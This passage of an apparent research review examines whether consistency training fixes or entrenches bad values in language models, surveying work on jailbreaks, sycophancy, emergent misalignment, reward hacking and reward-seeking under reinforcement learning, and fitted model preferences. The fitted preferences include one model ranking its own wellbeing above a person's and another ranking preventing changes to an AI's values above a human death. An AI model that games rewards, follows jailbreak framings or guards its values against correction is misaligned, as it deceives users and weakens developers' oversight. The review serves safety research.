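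Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the contradiction check for TruthfulQA. The check required two answers to get the same label if both were actually true or both actually false, and different labels otherwise. So if the model correctly labeled one absurd answer to a question as false, the check would force the right labels onto the rest. This may account for part of ICM's high score on that dataset. It also means that a method supposed to work without outside labels partly relied on them.

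The moral results on the Norm Bank and ETHICS don't depend on TruthfulQA, and four models showed the same pattern. Still, given the trouble with Alpaca, it would be good for another group to replicate them.

### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

While ICM compares a model's answers to different questions, invariance training compares its answers to different versions of the same question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it at Google DeepMind against sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a harmful request, for example as part of a role-play, that gets a model to comply when it would normally refuse.

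In both cases the model behaves well when someone asks it plainly and badly when the same request comes with misleading additions. Irpan and colleagues call the plain version the clean prompt and the other the wrapped prompt. Their main method is Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which earlier researchers developed. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developers fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. For example, if it says 2 + 2 is 4 when asked directly, it learns to say 4 to a user who likes the answer 5.

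They also introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which works on the model's activations as it reads the prompt. Training makes the following quantity small, averaged over the network's layers and over the words that the two prompts have in common at the end:

‖ h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model during training and h₀ for those of the model before training started.

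BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and neither harmed the models' general knowledge. BCT was much better at preventing jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, 5.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against the BCT model, and it answered 75.5 per cent of the harmless requests. For the ACT model, the figures were 38.1 and 88.3 per cent.

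Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that, because the clean answer is the target, "it is possible to train the model to be consistently *unsafe*". To avoid this, they trained only on prompts where the model's original answer was safe. This filter was sensible, but it relies on a judgment about right and wrong that came from outside the model. Without the filter, invariance training preserves whatever outlook the model shows when asked plainly.

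Suppose a model recommends torturing a senator when asked directly, but not when the user says he hopes for mercy. Invariance training would treat that hope as misleading and teach the model to ignore it. The model would become more consistent, but it would no longer respond to the only cue that sometimes improved its answers.

### Starting from a model that already misbehaves

Africa and Mani come closest to testing this. They took open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to misbehave in one of four ways:

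- reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by writing code that only passes the tests;
- emergent misalignment, which here means broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow task such as giving reckless financial advice;
- reliance on spurious correlations, for example rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions its ambience;
- sycophancy about arithmetic.

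They then applied one of seven consistency methods to each model and measured the misbehaviour again. The seven included BCT and ACT but not ICM. The other five have the model write answers and then select, filter, revise or score them before training on the result.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change with BCT, in points | Average change with ACT, in points |
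|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues but increased it for Africa and Mani, who attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used models that mostly answered clean prompts honestly. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often contained the sycophancy that the training was supposed to remove.

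The fall in emergent misalignment is more encouraging, because it shows that a model that starts out misaligned doesn't always become more so. But it is doubtful how much of the fall was due to consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani had models write one answer to each prompt and trained them on it, with no selection. This reduced emergent misalignment in 80 per cent of runs, although by less than one point on average. It didn't increase sycophancy, whereas several of the consistency methods did.

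Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Reward hacking takes a different form on every task, while sycophancy follows one simple pattern everywhere. They found that a small and a large model gave far more similar answers when the fault was sycophancy than when it was reward hacking. The explanation is tentative because they compared only four faults. If it is right, consistency training would tend to entrench Caligula's outlook, which is coherent by definition and so more like sycophancy than reward hacking.

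The models also complied more with harmful requests after consistency training, which gives some reason for caution even about the faults that declined. Before training, they almost never complied with a standard set of harmful requests, averaging 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards they averaged 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to apply ICM, or any other consistency training, to a model with a worked-out cruel, selfish or fanatical outlook. A model that flatters people about arithmetic has no such outlook, and one that gives reckless advice on many subjects may have no settled aim. Africa and Mani didn't test models that scheme against their developers, though they expect scheming to be one of the coherent faults.

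The existing results therefore don't settle whether consistency training would pull such a model back towards ordinary morality. When Wen and colleagues started ICM's search with labels that were all wrong, it mostly recovered, but an ordinary pretrained model was still scoring the labels. Nobody has tried the harder case, in which the model itself assigns higher probability to the cruel answers.

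One could fine-tune a pretrained model on a large body of writing by a single consistent tyrant, run ICM on the Norm Bank without mentioning him in the prompt, and compare the resulting labels with the annotators' labels and those the tyrant would give. Humane labels would mean that the much larger body of ordinary text from pretraining still determined the model's judgments. If the labels were cruel, one could vary the amount of the tyrant's writing to find out how much is needed to produce them. One could also train the same model with BCT, without a filter, to see whether it became harder to persuade it to abandon cruel judgments.

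## Experiments in which models acquire a general harmful or selfish outlook

Researchers have made models broadly harmful or selfish without consistency training. They trained the models on examples of bad behaviour, or rewarded behaviour that had bad side effects. Their results are still relevant to consistency training, because a method that favours uniform answers is more dangerous if models easily settle into a uniformly bad outlook.

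### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment, which they later reported in *Nature*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their experiment, in which they fine-tuned well-behaved models on conversations where the assistant supplies code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

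Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational didn't produce it either. This second control is more informative because the code was insecure, as in the main experiment, but the kind of assistant that would write it was different. The models seem to have generalised from the difference between an assistant that helps by supplying flawed code for a lesson and one that slips it to an unsuspecting user.

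Turner and colleagues soon found cleaner ways to produce the effect, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they report that their models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work, and that the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. "Coherent" has a weaker meaning here than in philosophy. An answer only has to make sense as a reply to the question, so a model could score 100 per cent while contradicting itself from one conversation to the next.

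Training examples do not have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In 2025, Anders Woodruff produced it with examples that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Most answers from such models are not villainous, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and tested them on 2,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. Another model rated the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for clearly evil. The average was 27.7, compared with 49.9 for the original models when they were told to be evil. On Betley's eight test questions, a model that Li and colleagues had trained on bad medical advice gave answers that were both harmful and intelligible only 4.5 per cent of the time.

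### Why a general fault may be easier to learn than a narrow one

Training a model on examples of bad medical advice tends to make it misbehave more broadly, even though a model that gave bad medical advice and behaved well otherwise would fit the examples perfectly. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this in "Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard". "We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment" reports their main finding that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data than a narrowly misaligned one. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training examples, so the general solution is better even at the narrow task.

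A plausible explanation is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn more. The model has to give bad advice, recognise when a question is medical, and avoid giving bad advice on other subjects. The general solution requires only giving bad advice, and pretraining data already contains plenty of that. Experiments with small changes to a model support this explanation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that the usual fine-tuning technique can make, is enough to misalign a model broadly.

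If general faults are easy to learn, that is a problem for any training that favours simple, uniform behaviour. A model that is harmful on medical questions and decent on everything else could become uniform by becoming harmful everywhere, and the result of Soligo and colleagues suggests that this change would be easy to learn.

But the comparison left out a third model, one that also gives good medical advice. It is as uniform as the generally harmful one, but Soligo and colleagues had no reason to consider it because they were training on bad medical advice. Consistency training doesn't require bad advice, so it could just as well remove the fault, as happened in most of Africa and Mani's runs with emergent misalignment. The finding about loss therefore shows that a general fault is favored over a narrow one when the model must have some fault, not that it is favored over no fault at all.

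### Whether the harmful answers form one outlook

Betley and colleagues suggested that their models had acquired a "malicious persona", and later researchers found features inside such models that look like one. If so, fine-tuning has produced something a little like Caligula, but Li and colleagues think the persona explanation is mostly wrong.

Before any harmful training, the researchers recorded the original model's activations as it read the training prompts, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre, fine-tuned the model, and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Answers to prompts further from the centre tended to be less evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For the models before fine-tuning,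 it was −0.07.

Caligula's cruelty doesn't fade like this. He would be as cruel about gardening as about senators, provided that gardening gave him an opening.

The correlation probably makes the models' behaviour look a bit more regular than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators, at about 0.6. In the advice datasets, though not in the insecure code dataset, prompts near the centre tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful.

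Other results in the same paper are harder to reconcile with a settled outlook. Li and colleagues added random scraps of text to the end of Betley's eight questions, which barely changed their meaning. The ratings for a single question then had an average spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A person whose answer to a moral question changed with irrelevant text would not count as having a view on it. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the training also became about half as effective on average.

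Li and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside the models. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets share a "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that can be removed to make a model behave better. Li and colleagues found that the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its rate of harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. If both models had acquired the same harmful outlook, removing either direction should have reduced the medical model's harmful answers.

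Their argument that emergent misalignment must be different from adopting a persona is weaker. It rests on the claim that models instructed to be evil show no relation between distance and evilness. The average correlation for the instructed models was close to zero, at −0.08, but the four individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so at least two of the models did show a relation. A persona that appears only in some settings would also fit much of the evidence.

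The models in these experiments are far from ideally coherent. Their tendency to harm is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data that produced it, and it is doubtful that a single aim explains it. Consistency training might make the tendency more systematic or average it away.

### How easily the effect reverses

If emergent misalignment were a stable state, a few good examples shouldn't undo it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of well-behaved examples appeared to return misaligned models to normal almost at once, but the models were responding largely to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After matching the lengths while preserving the meaning, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign a model. They found little evidence of a stable internal change accompanying the bad behaviour.

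This suggests that neither state is firmly fixed, and that a model's behavior roughly follows its most recent training examples. A developer who has good examples and knows when to use them may therefore be able to correct a misaligned model. It is less clear how consistency training would do so, because it trains the model only on its own answers and adds no new examples of good conduct.

### Training a self-interested agent

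Emergent misalignment is a by-product. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, set out to give models a definite outlook on purpose. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be *homo economicus*, the agent of economics textbooks who maximises his own payoff. This is close to the personal egoist. They fine-tuned another copy to be *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted as he does. Its utility is

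u = ½ · (what I expect to earn) + ½ · (what I would earn if the other player used my strategy)

The data for each agent were 400 examples from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. One player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before making their own. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. Each agent is equally likely to move first or second, and it assumes that others cooperate as often as human players did in an earlier experiment. Two strategies compare as follows under these conditions.

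| Strategy | Expected points | Points against a copy of oneself | Equal mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when first, betray when second | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, return cooperation when second | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

The self-interested agent should choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second. Each training example spelled out this kind of reasoning and ended with the best choice.

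Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on new payoffs and on two games not in the training data. In the trust game, one player may give the other money, which grows when it is handed over, and the other may return some or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses, both get almost nothing.

| | Humans | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
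|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts the offer in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested agent never returned a favour in the game it had trained on, but it was less selfish than the human volunteers in the other two, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, it gave some of the money back more than half the time, although keeping the money always pays more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected the least generous offer every time, although accepting always pays more, and so received 10 points instead of 15.

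Its actions didn't fit its beliefs very well either, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. When it moved first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always cooperated. In one version, it estimated a 50 per cent chance that the other player would cooperate if it cooperated, and a 47 per cent chance if it betrayed them. By those estimates, cooperating would earn it 27.5 points and betraying about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many cases in which cooperating first was the better choice.

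Lu and colleagues also gave the agents moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. All the models answered that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The agents were then asked how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to *buy* a car that saves as many lives as possible. The self-interested agent averaged 87.5 when the imagined fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral agent gave about 66 in both cases.

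Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as self-interest carrying over to a new domain. But the agent is a passenger in both stories, so its own life is equally at risk. A consistent egoist who didn't care about his relatives would refuse the car both times. When asked about a car that protects its passengers at all costs, which an egoist should want, the agent scored 0 with a family member on board. The training clearly changed the agent, but the result is hard to call selfishness.

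In a third test, pairs of agents set prices in a simulated market. The self-interested pair charged more than the moral pair, but less than two copies of the original GPT-4o when the prompt stressed long-run profit. Each pairing had only three runs per prompt. The fine-tuning seems to have done no general damage, since Lu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models resisted jailbreaks better than the original did. Narrow training in selfishness doesn't always spread to other behavior the way training on insecure code does.

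The most coherent egoists in the study were OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had been trained to reason about science and code but not fine-tuned to be selfish. They almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, and they predicted little cooperation from others. They may just have treated the games as puzzles with a right answer. Still, if training for reasoning makes models behave this way by default, that effect matters more than any deliberate attempt to make them selfish.

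### Which traits spread when training rewards results

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some researchers now treat this as a kind of natural selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple version for a common method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that beat the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers, and Ā is its average advantage over the group in standard deviations, then each batch raises its weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

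Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose the behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives. Its advantage over the group is then (1 − π)g, while that of the alternatives is −πg. The log-odds of the behaviour therefore grow by

ΔL = 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers increases in frequency about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, and a behaviour that gets no extra reward doesn't spread at all. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps to predict its frequency afterwards, but that the prediction improves when it also includes how much the reward favours the behaviour.

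The formula suggests that a reward for consistency would strengthen whichever outlook is already in the majority. Suppose that answers are either kind or cruel, and that each answer's reward is the share of answers in its group that agree with it. The more common type then gets the higher reward, so an outlook that starts at 1 per cent of answers shrinks, while one that starts at 60 per cent grows until it replaces the other.

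Training that rewards results can favour a trait that is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, predicts that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will score highly and does that.

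Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a developer runs 100 rounds of training. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of reward-seeking both get 100 rounds of practice. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over ten environments, each local trick gets 10. In each environment, reward-seeking gets the same 10 plus whatever carries over from the other 90, which makes 55 if half carries over. With a hundred environments, each local trick gets 1 and reward-seeking gets 50.5.

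In the toy model, making the training more diverse can cancel the benefit of making reward-seeking rarer at the start. The model's author assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills, and warns against taking the details seriously. A reader of the post adds that arithmetic also works across many environments. So the argument favours general strategies of every kind, and honesty could be one of them if graders reliably rewarded it.

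The evidence that training makes models seek reward is mixed so far. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. The later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that reward-seeking isn't automatic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

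Even a model that seeks reward may lack a coherent outlook. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for anything that makes a model more likely to take actions it expects to have a certain result. Its examples include the motivation to close every bracket in a piece of code. Training can select for hundreds of such motivations without organizing them into an overall plan.

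One small experiment comes closer to training without any outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) prompted a model with two billion parameters to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used that number as the reward. Zhong did this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and no two runs produced quite the same model. One model professed love for the universe, another expressed loyalty to the Party, and another announced that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model had always said that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions said that they were other companies' models, and one said that it was the Guardian Angel of China.

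Zhong found these personas largely self-consistent. If that holds in larger models, then when a model is the only judge, its starting point doesn't determine which outlook it settles into, and chance plays a large part. But Zhong calls the work a toy project, and the model rewarded answers it approved of rather than answers that were consistent with each other. Many of the trained models had also started saying yes to any question, so when one claimed to be conscious, to have feelings and to be suffering, the three answers may have matched only because it said yes to everything.

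## How coherent the values of existing models are

A model can give matching answers just by saying yes to everything, as some of Zhong's models did, so researchers measuring coherence have to vary the question. Some reword moral dilemmas and find quite a few contradictions in the written replies. Others make a model choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and find that its choices fit a fairly orderly ranking.

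### Rewording a dilemma

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure moral consistency. They reworded 10,000 moral questions to get 50,000, had 11 models answer them, and turned each answer into a "rule of thumb", a short statement of what people should do. Their score, also called SaGE, is meant to be higher when a model's rules stay similar in meaning across wordings of the same question. No model scored above 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the more capable GPT-4. On two standard tests of truthfulness and common sense, consistency and accuracy were not directly related.

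Similarity is a rough guide to coherence, since "you should lie" and "you shouldn't lie" use almost the same words. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looked for contradictions directly, using four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and you tell her that he is at the grocery store. Each scenario had nine prompts, of which three appealed to duties and rules, three to consequences and three to virtues of character. Every prompt ended by asking whether the action was morally correct.

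Three open models answered the 36 prompts. Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. Nokhiz and colleagues compared replies only within the same scenario, school of thought and model, which gave three pairs for each combination. Each cell in the table shows how many conflicts they found among the nine pairs from all three models.

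| Scenario | Duties | Consequences | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing a library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing which hospital programme to fund | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of "up to 78%", but that figure comes from one cell of their results table, in which seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent. The models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence about the best systems.

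Some of the conflicts are doubtful too. One dementia prompt contains the objection that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another contains the objection that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The question "Is this morally correct?" follows each objection, so it refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. The model Llama-3.1-8B replied to both that the lie could be compassionate. Few people would call these replies contradictory, but Nokhiz and colleagues found a mismatch because one reply made the right choice depend on motives and consequences and the other on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm.

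*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test on stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they were given the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. The format of the prompt mattered most. Two structured ways of asking for a verdict produced the same one only 67.6 per cent of the time.

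Some of the changes in verdict with point of view might be defensible, because a reader has reason to distrust a narrator describing his own quarrel. A verdict that depends on where the instructions appear is harder to defend. Verdicts flipped most often in ambiguous cases, especially when the model had first blamed nobody.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same moral question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley problem 30 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of the time when given the same prompt nine days later.

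### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came to a very different view of models' values in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and averaged the results.

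They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the averages. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is 0.7 above y and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the choices well, the preferences aren't coherent in this sense.

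The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed when the questions contained typing errors or were in one of six other languages.

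Some of the values were objectionable. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. More reassuringly, larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

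The ten-to-one figures need some care. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, one life in the country with the higher b equals exp(gap in b / a) lives in the other. If the gap is 0.7, then with the variances above the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 76 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is about 2 to 1 if a is 1 and about 10 to 1 if a is 0.3, although the choice between single lives is the same in both cases. A high rate can therefore come partly from a model's insensitivity to how many people it saves, which is also a serious fault but isn't the same as caring ten times as much about the Japanese.

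### Whether the method creates the preferences

A model that has no preference between two lives can't report this if "A" and "B" are the only permitted answers. Mazeika and colleagues reply that indifference still shows up in the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B", so averaging over the two orders gives each option 50 per cent. This answers only part of the objection, because a faint association with one country could still tip every close choice the same way. The resulting ranking would be perfectly orderly, but the fitted utilities wouldn't show whether it came from a conviction or from a habit of breaking ties.

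Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They turned 100 of the outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder might run from a deep recession to a very mild one. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers an ordinary recession to some other misfortune, it should prefer a milder recession at least as often.

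On average, only 59.5 per cent of these comparisons rose up the ladder without a dip, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1. Letting these two models reason first raised their scores to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent respectively.

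A model fails a whole comparison in this test if it chooses a better version even one time fewer, out of 20 trials, than the version below it. But it passes if its answers never change. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend, so part of its apparent coherence may come from answers that stayed the same as the versions improved.

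The setting in which a model chooses can also change its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

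It is also unclear how far these rankings guide behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the basic finding in seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of choices left out of the fit. They then told each model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well instead, they preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

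The preferences may still be real. A conscientious translator works equally hard for a charity she likes and one she finds dull. The models did write worse when success would fund something harmful.

Other experiments find that preferences do affect what models choose to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

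### How both findings can be true

Averaging accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. Two of its replies will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but if it chooses 20 times, A will get a majority about 95 per cent of the time. The model's preference will therefore seem unstable to a researcher who compares pairs of replies and stable to one who averages its choices.

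The studies also differ in what they compare. Nokhiz and colleagues counted conflicts between the reasons given in two replies, even when both replies favoured the same act. Such conflicts can't appear when a model answers with a single letter, because the answer contains no reasons.

How coherent a model appears also depends on how difficult the questions are. Many of Mazeika and colleagues' pairs are easy. For example, almost anyone would rather receive a kayak than have an asteroid devastate the Earth. A model can rank such outcomes reliably and still give inconsistent answers about whether to lie to a dying woman. This fits Trhlik and colleagues' finding that rankings were most stable for world events such as nuclear war and less stable for outcomes about human lives and animals.

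Models also seem better at ordering outcomes than at judging how far apart they are. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically varied by a factor of about 2.5 across the five settings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

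### Whether coherence must come before alignment

Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that coherence is "a prerequisite for alignment rather than a consequence of it". They are right that an aligned model needs a good deal of coherence. If a model judges the same lie differently when the prompt's format changes, at least one of its judgments is wrong, and we can't learn much about its behaviour in one format from a safety test in another.

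But coherence may not have to come first. If the right answers agree with one another, a model that learns to give them will become coherent as a result. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values without first making it coherent. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, with profiles from census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's votes. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. One measure of its coherence, how often it named its own highest-utility option in open-ended questions, fell slightly, from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

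Coherence also isn't enough to make a model's values good. GPT-4o's preferences about human lives were orderly enough for Mazeika and colleagues to calculate appalling exchange rates from them. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. A model that avoided these questions more consistently would be more coherent but less useful to anyone who needed the truth.

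De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a model became more consistent during training while its judgment got slightly worse by two other measures. They had a small Gemma model write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, judge them in pairs, and learn from its own preferences. The training rewarded good arguments, so it wasn't consistency training in the strict sense. Reversing the order of the options in a difficult moral choice changed the model's verdict 14.3 per cent of the time before training and 6.6 per cent of the time afterwards. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

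Showing the original model four well-chosen example answers made it even more consistent, with only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts depending on the order. The model also sided less often with whoever was telling the story. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 5.2 per cent without the examples.
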